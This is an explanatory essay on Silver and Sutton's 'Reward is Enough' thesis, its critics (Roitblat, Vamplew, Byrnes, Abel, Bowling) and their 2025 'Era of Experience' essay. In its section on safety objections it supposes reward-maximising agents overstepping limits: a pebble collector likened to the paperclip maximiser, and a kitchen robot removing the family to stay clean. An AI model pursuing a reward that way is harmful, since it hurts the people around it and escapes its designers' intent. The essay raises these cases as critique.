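# From "Reward is Enough" (2021) to "Welcome to the Era of Experience" (2025): Silver and Sutton's reinforcement-learning thesis

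## The 2021 claim that maximising reward is enough for intelligence

Reinforcement learning (RL) is a branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and error to maximise its total reward. The reward is a number the system receives at each step that measures progress towards a goal. In May 2021, *Reward is enough* (Silver, Singh and colleagues, *Artificial Intelligence*, volume 299) proposed that this one objective could account for intelligence in general. Its four authors, researchers at Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, argued that perception, language, social skill and the other abilities of animals and people all serve the pursuit of reward. They suggested that a machine that learned to maximise reward well enough might become generally intelligent. Over the next few years, large language models, which learn mainly from human writing, became the most general AI systems.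 Two of the four researchers, David Silver and Richard Sutton, restated their case in April 2025 in "Welcome to the Era of Experience", a preprint chapter for the MIT Press book *Designing an Intelligence*.

Silver is best known for DeepMind's game-playing programs. He had left the company by January 2026 and now runs Ineffable Intelligence, a London start-up that aims to reach superintelligence through RL, according to Kahn (2026) in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"*. Sutton shared the 2024 Turing Award, the highest honour in computing, with Andrew Barto. The ACM, which gives the award, credited the pair with the conceptual and algorithmic foundations of RL (ACM, 2025). The other two authors, Satinder Singh and Doina Precup, were DeepMind colleagues who had long worked in RL.

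### The reinforcement-learning problem

The RL problem has two parts, an agent and an environment. At each time step *t*, the agent receives an observation Oₜ and outputs an action Aₜ. The action can depend on the whole history Hₜ = O₁, A₁, …, Oₜ₋₁, Aₜ₋₁, Oₜ, so Silver and colleagues write the agent as a function, Aₜ = α(Hₜ). The environment then produces the next observation, Oₜ₊₁ = ε(Hₜ, Aₜ, ηₜ), where ηₜ represents chance. The agent is only the part that makes decisions, so a robot's arms and cameras belong to the environment, as do other people. The agent has limited memory and must work in real time, since a lion can attack while the agent is still computing whether to run.

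The reward Rₜ is a special observation, always a single number, and the agent's objective is to maximise a cumulative total of it. That total may be a sum over a fixed number of steps, an average per step, or a discounted sum such as Rₜ₊₁ + γRₜ₊₂ + γ²Rₜ₊₃ + …, where γ is between 0 and 1 and gives later rewards less weight. A designer can combine several aims into the reward by weighting them, and a person can supply it directly with a thumbs-up or a survey answer. Sutton's undated slides, *The Increasing Role of Sensorimotor Experience in AI*, say many people object to the idea because a single number from outside the mind seems too small and too demeaning to represent goals such as raising a family or saving the planet.

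An agent can learn even when rewards are rare, because it can learn to predict them. Sutton described the mechanism in an interview for AIhub's *What is AI?* (2021). A chess player's reward is zero until the game ends, but the player has a sense throughout of whether it is going well. In RL this sense is the value function, an estimate of the reward still to come, which the agent learns from the outcomes of earlier play. The agent can learn from any change in this estimate, well before the game ends. The agent also learns a policy, its rule for choosing actions.

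Language models start with pretraining, in which developers train a model to predict the next piece of text in a very large body of mostly human writing. Unlike reinforcement learning, pretraining involves no reward, and the model's output doesn't affect the text that comes next. Pretraining is a way of imitating human data, as is behavioural cloning, in which a system learns to reproduce a teacher's recorded actions. Both are closely related to supervised learning, in which the training data supply the correct answer for each example. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) usually comes after pretraining. People judge the model's outputs, often by picking the better of two, and developers turn those judgements into a reward, commonly by training a second model to predict them. "Reward is Enough" defines reward in a way that allows for such feedback, but it gives RLHF little attention.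 It cites an early RLHF experiment, on summarising text, only as a success for behavioural cloning.

The article builds on a view of AI's history from *The Bitter Lesson*, in which Sutton (2019) argued that, in the long run, general methods that exploit ever cheaper computation, above all search and learning, beat methods that build in human knowledge. *Reward is enough* extends a similar preference from methods to objectives. Researchers had defined a separate goal for each ability (parsing for language, object recognition for vision), and the article proposed reward maximisation as the single goal for all of them.

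### A hypothesis, a conjecture and an older claim

"Reward is Enough" makes two claims of different strength. The reward-is-enough hypothesis is that intelligence and its associated abilities "can be understood as subserving the maximisation of ...", meaning that they help an agent gain more reward from its environment. This explains what the abilities are for but leaves open how the agent acquired them, so the hypothesis fits a newborn gazelle that flees a lion before it has had time to learn as well as it fits a chess program. The second claim is an engineering conjecture that sufficiently powerful RL agents in sufficiently complex environments will in practice develop sophisticated intelligence. If the conjecture is right, Silver and colleagues write, it offers "a complete pathway" to building artificial general intelligence.

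One can accept the hypothesis and reject the conjecture. Somebody might agree that a squirrel's abilities all serve to keep it fed, but doubt that any machine could acquire them by trial and error in a feasible amount of time. Sutton relied on this distinction a few months after publication. When the psychologist Stephen Hanson complained in the AIhub interview that the paper had little on how agents form internal models of the world, Sutton replied that reward is enough "for the problem, in my eyes, not for the solution". That is a more modest claim than "Reward is Enough" makes in its abstract, which suggests that powerful RL agents "could constitute a solution to artificial general intelligence".

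Both claims also differ from the reward hypothesis, an older proposal of Sutton's with a similar name. It holds that all we mean by goals and purposes can be "well thought of" as maximising the expected total of a received scalar signal, in Sutton's wording as given in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2023). Silver and colleagues explain in a footnote that the reward hypothesis is about whether rewards can express every goal, while reward-is-enough is about the abilities that "arise implicitly from the pursuit of any one such goal".

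The claim that maximising reward is enough for intelligence is separate from the claim that reward can express any goal. Even if some human goals cannot be expressed as a reward, an agent with a plain numerical reward for food could still develop every ability that "Reward is Enough" lists. And even if reward can express any goal, agents that pursue one such goal might stay narrow. Bowling and colleagues later worked out the conditions that preferences must satisfy to be expressed as a reward.

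The 2021 hypothesis is also stronger than the truism that a designer can get a behaviour by rewarding it, for instance by giving a reward for each grammatical sentence. "Reward is Enough" claims that grammar, along with much else, would emerge in an agent whose reward has nothing to do with grammar.

### From rich environments to many abilities

The argument begins with the premise that the world is so varied that doing well in it takes many abilities. A squirrel whose reward is a full stomach must recognise good nuts, handle them, plan where to bury them and remember the places. It must also mislead other animals about those places so that they don't steal the nuts. A kitchen robot rewarded for cleanliness must tell clean utensils from dirty ones and handle them. Language would help it predict the next mess from conversation, and social skill would help it encourage small children to make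 less mess.

The next step follows almost by definition. If high reward in some environment requires an ability, then any behaviour that maximises reward there must include that ability. One simple reward can therefore require the whole collection of abilities, without a separate objective for each. Critics soon called this reasoning circular, and TechTalks, in *Building artificial intelligence* (2021), published the complaint that the thesis is too vague to mean much. On its own, the step carries no information about the world. The argument depends on the premise that real environments are rich enough to require everything we call intelligence. The conjecture also requires that an agent that keeps adjusting its behaviour to raise its reward must eventually acquire whatever abilities its environment keeps demanding.

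Silver and colleagues also argue that reward maximisation helps explain why abilities arise. A researcher who defines perception as labelling images can describe what it takes to tell a crocodile from a log, but cannot explain why an animal would need to. It needs to avoid being eaten, and how dangerous a mistake is depends on whether the animal is walking or swimming. Game theorists often define social intelligence as reaching an equilibrium, a set of strategies from which no player gains by departing alone. An agent that maximises its own reward may do better, because it can exploit the mistakes of weak opponents. Abilities that develop to serve one goal are also integrated from the start, whereas researchers who build them separately must find a way to combine them afterwards.

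General intelligence is the hardest case for this claim. Other researchers had defined it as performing well across many environments with many goals. "Reward is Enough" argues that a single reward in a single environment would produce it if the environment is complex enough, because even an animal rewarded only for staying fed has to forage, fight and flee, and to switch between them as circumstances change.

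Innate knowledge is harder to explain through reward maximisation. A gazelle cannot learn to flee by trial and error if its first error kills it. Silver and colleagues attribute such knowledge to evolution in animals and to design in machines, and they expect learned knowledge to matter more as environments grow richer and lives longer. Knowledge from pretraining on human text could count as supplied by design, though they do not raise this possibility.

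The best-known example in the article is an agent that receives +1 each time it collects a round pebble. It needs to recognise pebbles and pick them up. To collect more, it has to navigate to pebble beaches, store what it finds, and understand how waves and tides move pebbles. It could collect still more by persuading people to help, using tools and vehicles, or quarrying stone and shaping new pebbles. In the most extreme case, the agent invents pebble-collecting technologies and builds a corporation, even though it is rewarded only for collecting pebbles and not for any of these abilities.

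The authors use this example to answer people who think that only a carefully designed reward could produce general intelligence. They argue that the complexity comes from the environment, so even an innocuous reward would lead to much the same abilities. A squirrel that maximised its survival time or its number of offspring would still have to see, move and handle objects.

The pebble example shows how much ability an agent would need to collect as many pebbles as possible, but not whether it would ever learn that much. An agent that does tolerably well on the nearest beach may never discover quarrying, because a long run of clumsy attempts at it would yield no pebbles. A reward this simple also requires a rich environment. A lecturer at McGill University, in course slides also titled *Reward is Enough*, accepts the natural world and perhaps some simulated worlds as rich enough, but adds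 that most environments in RL research are "definitely NOT rich enough".

### The evidence from games and robots

AlphaZero, a DeepMind program for board games, is the main exhibit. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, gave it the rules of chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go, and no human games to study. A neural network with random initial settings took in a board position and produced two outputs: a probability for each move, *p*, and an estimate of the result, *v*. A search procedure used both to explore possible continuations, and arrived at revised move probabilities, π. The program played against itself, choosing moves for both sides by search, and scored each finished game *z* as +1 for a win, 0 for a draw or −1 for a loss. Training then adjusted the network to reduce

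(z − v)² − π · log p + c‖θ‖²

The first term pulls the estimate *v* towards the actual result, the second pulls the move probabilities towards those of the search, and the last discourages large values in the network's parameters θ. The updated network played the next round of games.

AlphaZero overtook Stockfish, a champion chess program, within four hours of training. In a 100-game match, the fully trained version won 28, drew 72 and lost none. It examined about 80,000 positions a second, compared with Stockfish's 70 million. It also beat the champion shogi program Elmo, losing eight games out of 100, and won 60 of 100 games of Go against its predecessor. During training, it independently discovered the twelve most common human chess openings.

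AlphaZero matters to the 2021 argument because a signal for winning, given only at the end of each game, was enough to produce opening play, endgame technique and king safety together. Earlier Go researchers had tackled openings, tactics and endgames as separate problems and struggled to combine them. According to *Learning to Play* (2026), a text on RL and games, AlphaZero was the first program to show that generality and strength are compatible. However, only the algorithm is general. The DeepMind team trained a separate copy for each game, so no single AlphaZero network plays both chess and Go. The program also had 5,000 specialised chips to generate practice games and exact rules to search with, which nobody has for real-world tasks such as running a corporation.

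The other examples are similar. Agents that maximised their score in Atari 2600 video games learned the aspects of object recognition, navigation and motor control that each game required. Robots rewarded for successful grips learned to separate objects, grasp again after a poor hold, and track moving objects. Silver and colleagues concede that all these settings are "far narrower in scope" than the environments animals face, and claim only "some practical evidence" for their principle. None of the agents acquired language. In 2025, Silver and Sutton returned to the question of why RL had not moved from games to open-ended problems.

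### What later events could test

Much of "Reward is Enough" is too abstract to check, but its remarks on rival methods are fairly definite. It acknowledges that language modelling, which predicts text from a large body of writing, was already succeeding in 2021 and had brought progress on grammar, summarising and dialogue together. But it says that language modelling by itself "may not be sufficient" for language in its full richness. People combine words with sight and gesture, and use them to get things done, as when a salesperson learns to adjust a pitch to the customer. New situations, such as a new disease or technology, may also call for language that no existing text contains.

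Silver and colleagues were firmer about supervised learning from human data. They granted that, with enough data, "one might imagine" all the abilities of human intelligence emerging. But they wrote that supervised learning "cannot be enough" for a general-purpose intelligence that has to pursue non-human goals in non-human environments. Even where human data is plentiful, imitation may stay within behaviour that people already know. Given their concession, a model that learned broad human-level skills from human text alone would not contradict the article. A better test is whether such a model finds solutions that people have not found.

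"Reward is Enough" also argues that offline learning, which uses a fixed set of data without further interaction, may suffice only for problems that the data already largely solve. For example, many recordings of squirrels gathering nuts would be unlikely to show how to build a nut harvester. An agent that can act and observe the results can find and correct the gaps in its knowledge.

These judgements apply to each method in isolation, so a system that learns first from human text and then from reward does not contradict them. "Reward is Enough" does not require an agent to begin without human help, and it includes teachers and libraries among the things that might shape the agent. But the success of such a system would also be hard to count as evidence for the paper's thesis, since it could be due to the text, the reward or the combination.

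The conjecture is much harder to test. Silver and colleagues give no date for it and no algorithm. They say a good agent might rely on "as-yet-undiscovered algorithms", and they leave the question of how to maximise reward effectively to the rest of the field. They offer no theoretical guarantee of sample efficiency (how much experience an agent would need), and they grant that one can construct environments in which learning fails. If an RL agent stays narrow, a defender can always reply that the agent was too weak or its environment too poor. Sutton has since put dates on the related question of when people will understand intelligence at a deep level. At a forum in July 2026, he gave a 10% chance that this will happen by 2030 and a 50% chance by 2040, as Jin Yezi (金叶子, 2026) reported for the Chinese outlet Yicai in *“经验时代”的ChatGPT时刻何时到来？*.

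## Objections to the claim from 2021 to 2023, and the answers to them

The early objections to "Reward is enough" were arguments rather than experiments, because nobody had an agent powerful enough to test the engineering conjecture. Some critics thought the reward-is-enough hypothesis had no content, while others were willing to accept it but disputed whether anybody could, or should, build intelligence this way. Most of the mathematical work from this period is about Sutton's older reward hypothesis.

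### Whether the hypothesis has any content

The data scientist Herbert Roitblat argued in TechTalks in July 2021 that the claim is circular. He said that Silver and colleagues define intelligence as the ability to achieve goals, measure success at goals by reward, and then explain intelligence by reward maximisation. He compared them to the character in a Molière comedy who says opium makes people sleep because it has a sleep-inducing power. On this view, "Reward is Enough" only redescribes problems that animals and programs have already solved.

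Roitblat added that a trait's usefulness need not be the reason it exists. He used an example from the biologists Stephen Jay Gould and Richard Lewontin about the decorated triangular spaces between the arches of St Mark's in Venice. The spaces suit their decoration, but they are there because the architect chose arches. An animal's ability could likewise be a by-product of something else.

Silver and colleagues had anticipated part of this objection. They claimed not only that a suitable reward can induce any given behaviour, but also that many different simple rewards would lead to similar abilities, which could turn out to be false. If capable agents rewarded for food, battery life and clean kitchens ended up with few abilities in common, that would count against the hypothesis. Abilities that arise as by-products are a problem for the hypothesis as an account of animals, but much less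 of a problem for the conjecture about machines, since a machine that acquires language as a by-product still has language.

Sutton conceded more in his AIhub conversation with Hanson in October 2021, saying that anything with a general computational ability to maximise reward is intelligent "almost by definition". He defended this as a statement of what a mind computes and why, which the neuroscientist David Marr had distinguished from the algorithms and physical machinery involved. Sutton thought AI researchers had neglected this question while they argued over neural networks and symbolic rules. Such a definition can be useful without being a discovery, but it needs other evidence to support it.

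Hanson asked Sutton where the rewards are when people sing or dance. He also described rats that kept pressing a lever for food and ignored a bowl of free food in the same box. The rats ate from the bowl only when the experimenters locked the lever, and they soon went back to check the lever. Sutton replied that "we don't know what our rewards are", and that they probably include a value placed on understanding the world for its own sake. That may well be true, but it makes the hypothesis very hard to refute for animals, because a defender can always suppose another hidden reward. Roitblat recalled that the linguist Noam Chomsky had made the same complaint about B. F. Skinner's behaviourism, which explained behaviour by its history of reinforcement. This is less of a problem for machines, because their designers know what the reward is.

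Roitblat's other main objection concerns learning, so it affects the conjecture. Reward, he wrote, can select among the behaviours an agent already produces but cannot create new ones. A mouse in a cave does not learn to fly and navigate by sonar, however useful that would be. AlphaZero's programmers had fixed its inputs, possible moves and search method, so it could not attempt Monopoly. Roitblat is right that reward cannot add basic actions, but an agent can combine the ones it has into behaviour that no programmer supplied, as AlphaZero did with its openings. An agent that can only press keys could in principle write any program. The agent still has to come across the useful combinations, however. And because people had already reduced chess to a search over moves, AlphaZero's success is little evidence about problems that nobody has reduced in this way.

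Glukhov (2022), in *Reward is not enough*, traced the claim to behaviourism and to "economic man", economists' model of a person who rationally maximises wealth. He argued that the typical innovator and the typical criminal both earn too little for expected reward to explain what they do. Silver and colleagues say RL differs from behaviourism because an RL agent builds and uses an internal state, but Glukhov replied that even radical behaviourists allowed for internal states. His economic examples are mostly evidence against equating reward with money, which the 2021 article does not do.

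### Whether one number is enough

In *Scalar reward is not enough* (Vamplew, Smith and colleagues, 2021; journal version 2022), twelve researchers led by Peter Vamplew of Federation University Australia accepted that agents should maximise reward but denied that the reward should be a single number, an assumption that the reward-is-enough hypothesis shares with the reward hypothesis. They proposed a vector instead, a list of numbers with one for each objective. Silver and colleagues had written that a single number can represent "weighted combinations of objectives", and Vamplew's group answered that some good compromises can never score highest under such a weighting.

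Suppose a driverless taxi gets a score for safety and a score for punctuality on each trip, and it has three ways of driving, with scores of (10, 0), (0, 10) and (4, 4). The designer wants the balanced one. With a weight *w* on safety and 1 − *w* on punctuality, the three are worth 10*w*, 10(1 − *w*) and 4. One of the first two is always at least 5, so (4, 4) always loses. But if the reward is the smaller of the two scores, (4, 4) wins.

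| Outcome | Equal weights | Weights 0.7 and 0.3 | Smaller score |
|---|---|---|---|
| (10, 0) | 5 | 7 | 0 |
| (0, 10) | 5 | 3 | 0 |
| (4, 4) | 4 | 4 | 4 |

The smaller score is still a single number, so the example shows a problem with linear weighting but not with scalar reward in general. It also assumes that the designer cares about each individual trip. A designer who cared only about long-run averages would do better with a taxi that alternated between the extremes, averaging (5, 5).

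In a later post, *Scalar reward is not enough for aligned AGI*, Vamplew, Foale and Dazeley (2022) accepted that a non-linear formula can solve this problem. But they noted that scores can rise and fall during an episode, so something outside the agent must keep the running totals, and the agent gets no reward until the end. An agent can still learn despite this delay, as AlphaZero did from results that came only at the end of each game. A designer can also avoid the delay by rewarding each change in the smaller running total, because those changes add up to the final score. The agent would then need to observe both totals, because its best next action depends on which score is behind.

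Lexicographic goals are a harder case for scalar reward. They give one objective absolute priority and use another only to break ties. If safety has priority over punctuality, both are scored in whole numbers from 0 to 100, and outcomes are certain, a reward of 101 × safety + punctuality gives the right order. When outcomes are uncertain, no fixed weight is large enough, because some chance of losing a point of safety will always be small enough to accept for a gain in punctuality. Vamplew and colleagues are therefore right that a single number cannot represent absolute priority in general. It is less clear that intelligence requires absolute priority, since even people who say that safety comes first accept the risk of driving to the shops.

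Vamplew, Foale and Dazeley also make a more practical argument about changing goals. An agent trained on one fixed mixture of objectives learns only about that mixture. If fuel becomes expensive and the designer changes the weights on the objectives, the agent has to learn a new policy, although it may keep what it knows about how the world works. An agent that receives the objectives separately can learn policies for several mixtures in advance and switch at once. This matters, they think, because human preferences can change quickly, as they have on climate change and public health. This is a good reason to build agents with several objectives, but it concerns how efficiently agents adapt. An agent whose one reward was its users' current approval would also have a reason to track their preferences. Silver and Sutton took up the idea of an adjustable reward function in 2025.

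Vamplew's group also appealed to biology. Evolution may have one criterion, reproductive success, but the animals it produces have many drives, which work on different timescales: pain needs an immediate response, while hunger can wait for hours or days. Salt alone triggers taste receptors, signals from the gut and detectors in the blood. In the conversation with Hanson, Sutton answered that people who want both an expensive car and a nice home do in the end choose between them, so what look like separate goals are strategies for obtaining one reward. In 2015, he had told Vamplew and his co-authors after a talk that "there is no such thing as a multiobjective problem". Animals' choices show that they resolve their conflicts somehow, but not that they do it by adding everything up on one stable scale, and Sutton himself called the single number his "null hypothesis".

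Unlike the other objections, the one about safety can assume that the hypothesis is true. Vamplew, Foale and Dazeley noticed that the pebble collector who founds a corporation closely resembles the paperclip maximiser, a hypothetical superintelligent machine that pursues its only goal, making paperclips, at humanity's expense. Silver and colleagues present the pebble collector's resourcefulness as a merit and do not discuss the danger. Glukhov made a similar point about their kitchen robot, which could maximise cleanliness by getting rid of the utensils, the pets and the family.

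Separate rewards for safety, legality and so on would help to the extent that designers think of the right ones. In some tests of harmful side effects, Vamplew's team found safe policies much easier to obtain with several objectives than with one. However, agents with several objectives usually need more computation, and a vector of rewards, like a single summed reward, omits any objective the designers forget. These problems are a reason to worry about what would happen if reward did produce intelligence, but they don't show that it would fail to do so.

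### What a reward can express

Precup and Singh, who wrote "Reward is enough" with Silver and Sutton, also worked on *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021), a mathematical study of what rewards can express. In it, a designer, Alice, has a task in mind and must convey it to an agent, Bob, through a reward alone. The reward must be Markov, which means it depends only on the present state and action (and perhaps the state that follows), not on earlier history. Alice's task can be a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies, or a ranking of sequences of states and actions. Abel and colleagues proved that each kind includes some tasks that no Markov reward can express.

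A very small example is enough to see why. An agent visits state 1 and state 2 in turn, whatever it does, and in each state it chooses action *a* or *b*. The task is to take the same action in both, so the policies *aa* and *bb* are acceptable while *ab* and *ba* are not. Write r₁ and r₂ for the rewards in the two states. Over one round,

V(aa) + V(bb) = r₁(a) + r₂(a) + r₁(b) + r₂(b) = V(ab) + V(ba).

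If *aa* and *bb* are both optimal, each has the highest possible value, M, and the left side is 2M. Neither *ab* nor *ba* can be worth more than M, so both must be worth exactly M for the right side to match, which makes the unacceptable policies optimal too. Discounting only multiplies the rewards in state 2 by a constant, so the argument still holds. Requiring only that *aa* and *bb* both score higher than the other two also fails, because the sums could not then be equal. Abel and colleagues proved the reverse case, in which the agent must take a different action in each state.

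A reward that depends on history avoids the problem. If the agent receives 1 in state 2 for repeating the action it just took in state 1, and 0 otherwise, then *aa* and *bb* earn 1 in every round and the other policies earn nothing. Google DeepMind (2021) illustrated the same difficulty with a robot that must go all the way round a grid in either direction, so its right next step depends on which way it has been going.

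Abel and colleagues set history-dependent rewards aside because Markov rewards are standard in RL and because the number of possible histories grows so fast that learning from them may be impractical. They provided an efficient method for finding a Markov reward when one exists and detecting when none does. They applied it to random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, typically with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting they tried, there were some sets that no Markov reward could express, so the failures are not confined to contrived puzzles. But the environment in "Reward is enough" produces each observation, including the reward, from the whole history, so the two-state example is not a counterexample to the 2021 definition.

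Bowling and colleagues then worked out exactly when the reward hypothesis holds. They began with preferences between histories, or between gambles over histories, and showed that a Markov reward can represent those preferences if and only if they meet five conditions:

- Completeness: for any two options, one is at least as good as the other, or they are equally good.
- Transitivity: if A is at least as good as B, and B as C, then A is at least as good as C.
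- Independence: a preference for A over B survives when the same chance of a third outcome, C, replaces part of each.
- Continuity: if B lies between A and C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.
- Temporal γ-indifference: putting the same experience *t* in front of two histories multiplies the strength of the preference between them by a factor γ(t) between 0 and 1.

Together, the five axioms make it possible to calculate the value of a history step by step, as u(t·h) = r(t) + γ(t)u(h), where *t·h* is the experience *t* followed by the history *h*. Without temporal γ-indifference, the other four (the standard axioms of rational choice) still guarantee a reward, which is the change in value that each new experience brings. But that reward may depend on the entire history, so an agent or observer with limited memory may be unable to compute it.

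These conditions clarify the earlier disputes. The same-action task violates temporal γ-indifference because the preferable action in state 2 is whichever of *a* and *b* was taken before, and no positive factor can reverse a preference. The taxi's smaller-score rule can satisfy the four standard axioms, but it needs a memory of the totals. Absolute priorities violate continuity. A goal such as maximising profit while keeping average pollution below a limit can also violate independence, since an option that breaks the limit on its own may satisfy it as part of a gamble.

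Both papers are more relevant to the reward hypothesis than to the 2021 claim, as Bowling and colleagues say of their own. "Reward is Enough" holds that a reward for collecting pebbles would be enough for intelligence, so the limits described in the two papers matter more to a designer who wants an intelligent agent to do something in particular. Abel and colleagues left for future work the question of whether reward can produce the right kind of cognition as well as the right behaviour.

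### Whether one reward can train a whole mind

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, had approached a similar question from neuroscience in *Reward Is Not Enough* (2021). He asked how one would design the brain of a bird that has to learn to sing. The brain already contains a circuit that judges the song, so the obvious choice is to reward better singing more. But the bird also has to divide its time between practising and looking for food, and under this reward a poor singer would find practice least rewarding when it needs it most. Rewarding bad singing would make the bird practise but would also teach it to sing badly. Rewarding improvement fails too, because a slow learner would earn too little reward to keep practising.

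The solution is to use two reward signals. The part of the brain that controls the song gets more reward when the song is good, and the part that allocates time gets more reward for practising when the song is bad. Byrnes, drawing on earlier research, says songbirds evolved this arrangement.

A commenter on Byrnes's post replied that a bird with a large enough brain and enough time could learn that practice leads to better singing later, so a single reward for good singing would be enough. In RL terms, its value function would come to include the benefits of future song. The commenter later withdrew most of this argument, but agreed with Byrnes that a perfect reward might be enough in principle and still not be available in practice. The birdsong case is therefore weak evidence against the hypothesis. It is better evidence against the conjecture, which is about what agents will learn in practice,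 because real birds have small brains and short lives.

In another of Byrnes's cases, a camper wakes to see a huge spider running at him. If the shock adjusted every connection in his brain to make such experiences less likely, he might learn to avoid the outback, but he might also learn to keep his eyes shut when he hears scuttling, or to stop recognising spiders. Further bites could correct these mistakes, but not if the brain computes its reward from the same perceptions that the reward is altering. Byrnes concluded that perception should learn mainly by prediction, without the main reward signal. *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience*, later published in *Asterisk* magazine, takes a similar view and says the brain probably has many specialised training signals for different regions.

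Byrnes mainly objected that Silver and colleagues had conflated evolution with learning during a lifetime. If the reward is reproductive success over many generations, then it was obviously enough to produce intelligence, because evolution produced people. If it is a single signal that trains a brain during its life, he argued that the claim is interesting but mostly false, since brains also rely on prediction, inborn circuits and separate signals for different parts.

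"Reward is enough" allows an agent to learn from predictions of its observations to obtain more reward, and notes that an agent's internal reward may differ from the design goal it serves. The bird's two signals could then both serve one overall goal. Byrnes expected the reply that a system with many parts is still RL, only more sophisticated, and said his only quarrel with it was that the article did not read that way. This reply saves the hypothesis, but it leaves evolution or an engineer to choose the internal signals, and the article does not explain how an engineer should choose them. Byrnes also focused his criticism of the 2025 essay on reward functions, as he recalls in *We need a field of Reward Function Design*.

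## What the 2025 essay conceded, kept and added

In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton divided the history of AI into three eras and placed the rise of language models in the second. In the era of simulation, RL programs mastered backgammon, Go, poker, StarCraft II and other tasks that a computer could simulate and score. In the era of human data, developers trained language models on human writing and tuned them to human preferences. In the era of experience, which they thought was about to begin, agents would learn mainly from the results of their own actions.

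Silver and Sutton attribute the success of language models to their breadth. Simulators pose closed problems with one precisely defined reward, whereas real-world problems are open-ended and have many rewards that seem ill-defined. RL agents did not make the move from simulators to the real world. Human writing, however, contains examples of an enormous range of tasks, so a model trained on it could do far more things than any game-playing agent, and most researchers moved from RL to language models. RLHF then allowed developers to do without much of classical RL. Human raters replaced the value function, knowledge from human text reduced the need to explore, and reasoning in human terms reduced the need for a model of the world.

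Silver and Sutton think that, in the change, the field lost agents' ability to discover knowledge for themselves, as AlphaZero had done in chess and Go. They cite AlphaProof, a DeepMind theorem prover, and DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese language model trained with RL to reason, as signs that this ability is returning.

### Four requirements

The essay lists four things that agents will need in the new period. One is a stream of experience, a single long sequence of actions and observations from which the agent keeps learning. Language models mostly handled short exchanges and carried little over from one to the next. A health assistant with its own stream could follow a user's sleep and exercise for months and recommend something with a long-term benefit but no immediate one. In a footnote, Silver and Sutton allow the agent to adapt by any means, including "in-context", which means responding to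 feedback in the text it is currently working from without changing its network. This broad definition makes the requirement easier to meet than the phrase "learn throughout a lifetime" suggests.

Agents will also need actions and observations beyond conversation. They might use a computer through the same screen and controls as a person, run code, read environmental sensors, or operate a telescope or a laboratory robot.

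"Welcome to the Era of Experience" argues that an agent's rewards should be grounded, meaning that they measure the consequences of its actions. In ordinary RLHF, a rater judges an answer before anyone has acted on it. Silver and Sutton call this prejudgement and argue that it limits the agent to strategies its raters appreciate. People can still supply grounded rewards. For example, a user can bake a cake from the agent's recipe and report how it tasted, whereas an expert who grades the recipe without baking it is prejudging it. The argument is sound, but people can often recognise a good answer that they could not have produced, so the limit may be well above the raters' own ability.

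Lastly, agents must plan from experience. An agent would learn a world model that predicts the effects of the agent's actions. Before recommending a gym or a health podcast, the assistant could predict how each would affect the user's heart rate and sleep. Silver and Sutton also expect agents to find more efficient ways of thinking than human language. They warn that imitation passes on human mistakes. A model trained on the expert reasoning of 5,000 years ago might have attributed physical events to spirits and would have needed experiments to learn otherwise.

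Much of this list restates the RL problem as the 2021 article defined it. The distinction between prejudged and grounded feedback is new. Under the 2021 definition, a thumbs-up counted as a reward whether or not the person had seen the results.

### The two texts compared

| Subject | 2021 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| RL in games and simulators | Some practical evidence for the general principle | Did not cross to open-ended problems | Concession |
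| Imitating human data | Might conceivably yield all human abilities | Does yield many, to a competent level | Emphasis |
| Limits of human data | Imitation may stay within known behaviour | Human data sets a ceiling | Kept |
| One simple reward | Enough for intelligence | An argument exists that it may be enough | Softer wording |
| Choice of reward | Matters little for producing intelligence | Central to steering the agent | New question |
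| Human feedback as reward | Allowed | Allowed, preferably about consequences | Emphasis |

Silver and Sutton came closest to changing their minds about the choice of reward. In 2021, Silver and his co-authors treated it as a minor matter. In 2025, Silver and Sutton wrote that pursuing a single reward "does not on the surface appear to meet the requirements" of a general AI that users can steer. The two statements are compatible, since an agent rewarded for collecting pebbles could become brilliant at it and still be useless to anybody who wanted something else. But in 2021 Silver and his co-authors had promised a path to general AI, and they had rejected a rival theory, that minds work to minimise surprise, partly because such a mind could not be directed towards many different goals. They did not apply that test to the pebble collector, which would also fail it.

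The concession about simulators concerns RL's record. It leaves the hypothesis intact, because nobody had yet put a powerful RL agent in a rich enough environment, but it weakens the case for the engineering conjecture. "Reward is Enough" presented AlphaZero as a small example of what richer environments would produce. In 2025, Silver and Sutton themselves wrote that the step to richer environments had failed for lack of well-defined rewards.

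On imitation, Silver and Sutton mostly restated a hypothetical remark from 2021 as an observation. Their 2025 wording about a single reward is softer, but they conceded less than it suggests. They write in a footnote that intelligence "can emerge naturally" from maximising reward, which is if anything a stronger claim than the original one that intelligence can be understood as serving reward. They add that the reward may come from human feedback, but the 2021 article had already allowed for that. Singh and Precup did not write the 2025 essay, so it doesn't show whether their views changed.

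Silver and Sutton kept the claim that human data is not enough and made it more urgent. They wrote that developers had used, or would soon use, most of the data good enough to improve a strong model, and that progress from supervised learning alone was "demonstrably slowing". They gave no measurements to support either statement. They wrote in one place that imitation "likely cannot" reach superhuman intelligence on many important topics and in another, more strongly, that agents trained this way cannot go beyond human knowledge at all. Silver repeated the general point at the 12th Heidelberg Laureate Forum. Physics World reported him as saying that giving a system what people already know leaves open how it can learn to solve problems for itself.

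### A reward that adjusts to the user

To make an agent steerable, the essay proposes a reward function that changes with the user's goal. Silver and Sutton describe it as a sketch of one possible approach, which works in four steps:

1. The user states a goal, such as "improve my fitness".
2. A neural network takes in the agent's dealings with the user and the environment, selects measured signals that suit the goal, such as heart rate, sleep duration and steps, and combines them into one number.
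3. The agent learns by RL to maximise that number.
4. The user reports how satisfied they are, and further training adjusts how the network selects and combines the signals.

In the simplest case, the network multiplies each signal *x* by a weight *w* and adds the results, so the reward is R = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …. Silver and Sutton describe the training as bi-level optimisation. At the lower level, the agent looks for the policy π(w) that earns the most reward under the current weights. At the upper level, training adjusts the weights to maximise F(π(w)), the user's satisfaction with the resulting behaviour. Silver and Sutton say that a small amount of human feedback could direct a large amount of autonomous learning this way.

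The output is still a single number, not the list of separate rewards that Vamplew and colleagues had called for. In another footnote, Silver and Sutton add that one may treat the user's feedback as the agent's one overall reward and the adjustable function as a way to obtain it. The idea builds on earlier work on RL.

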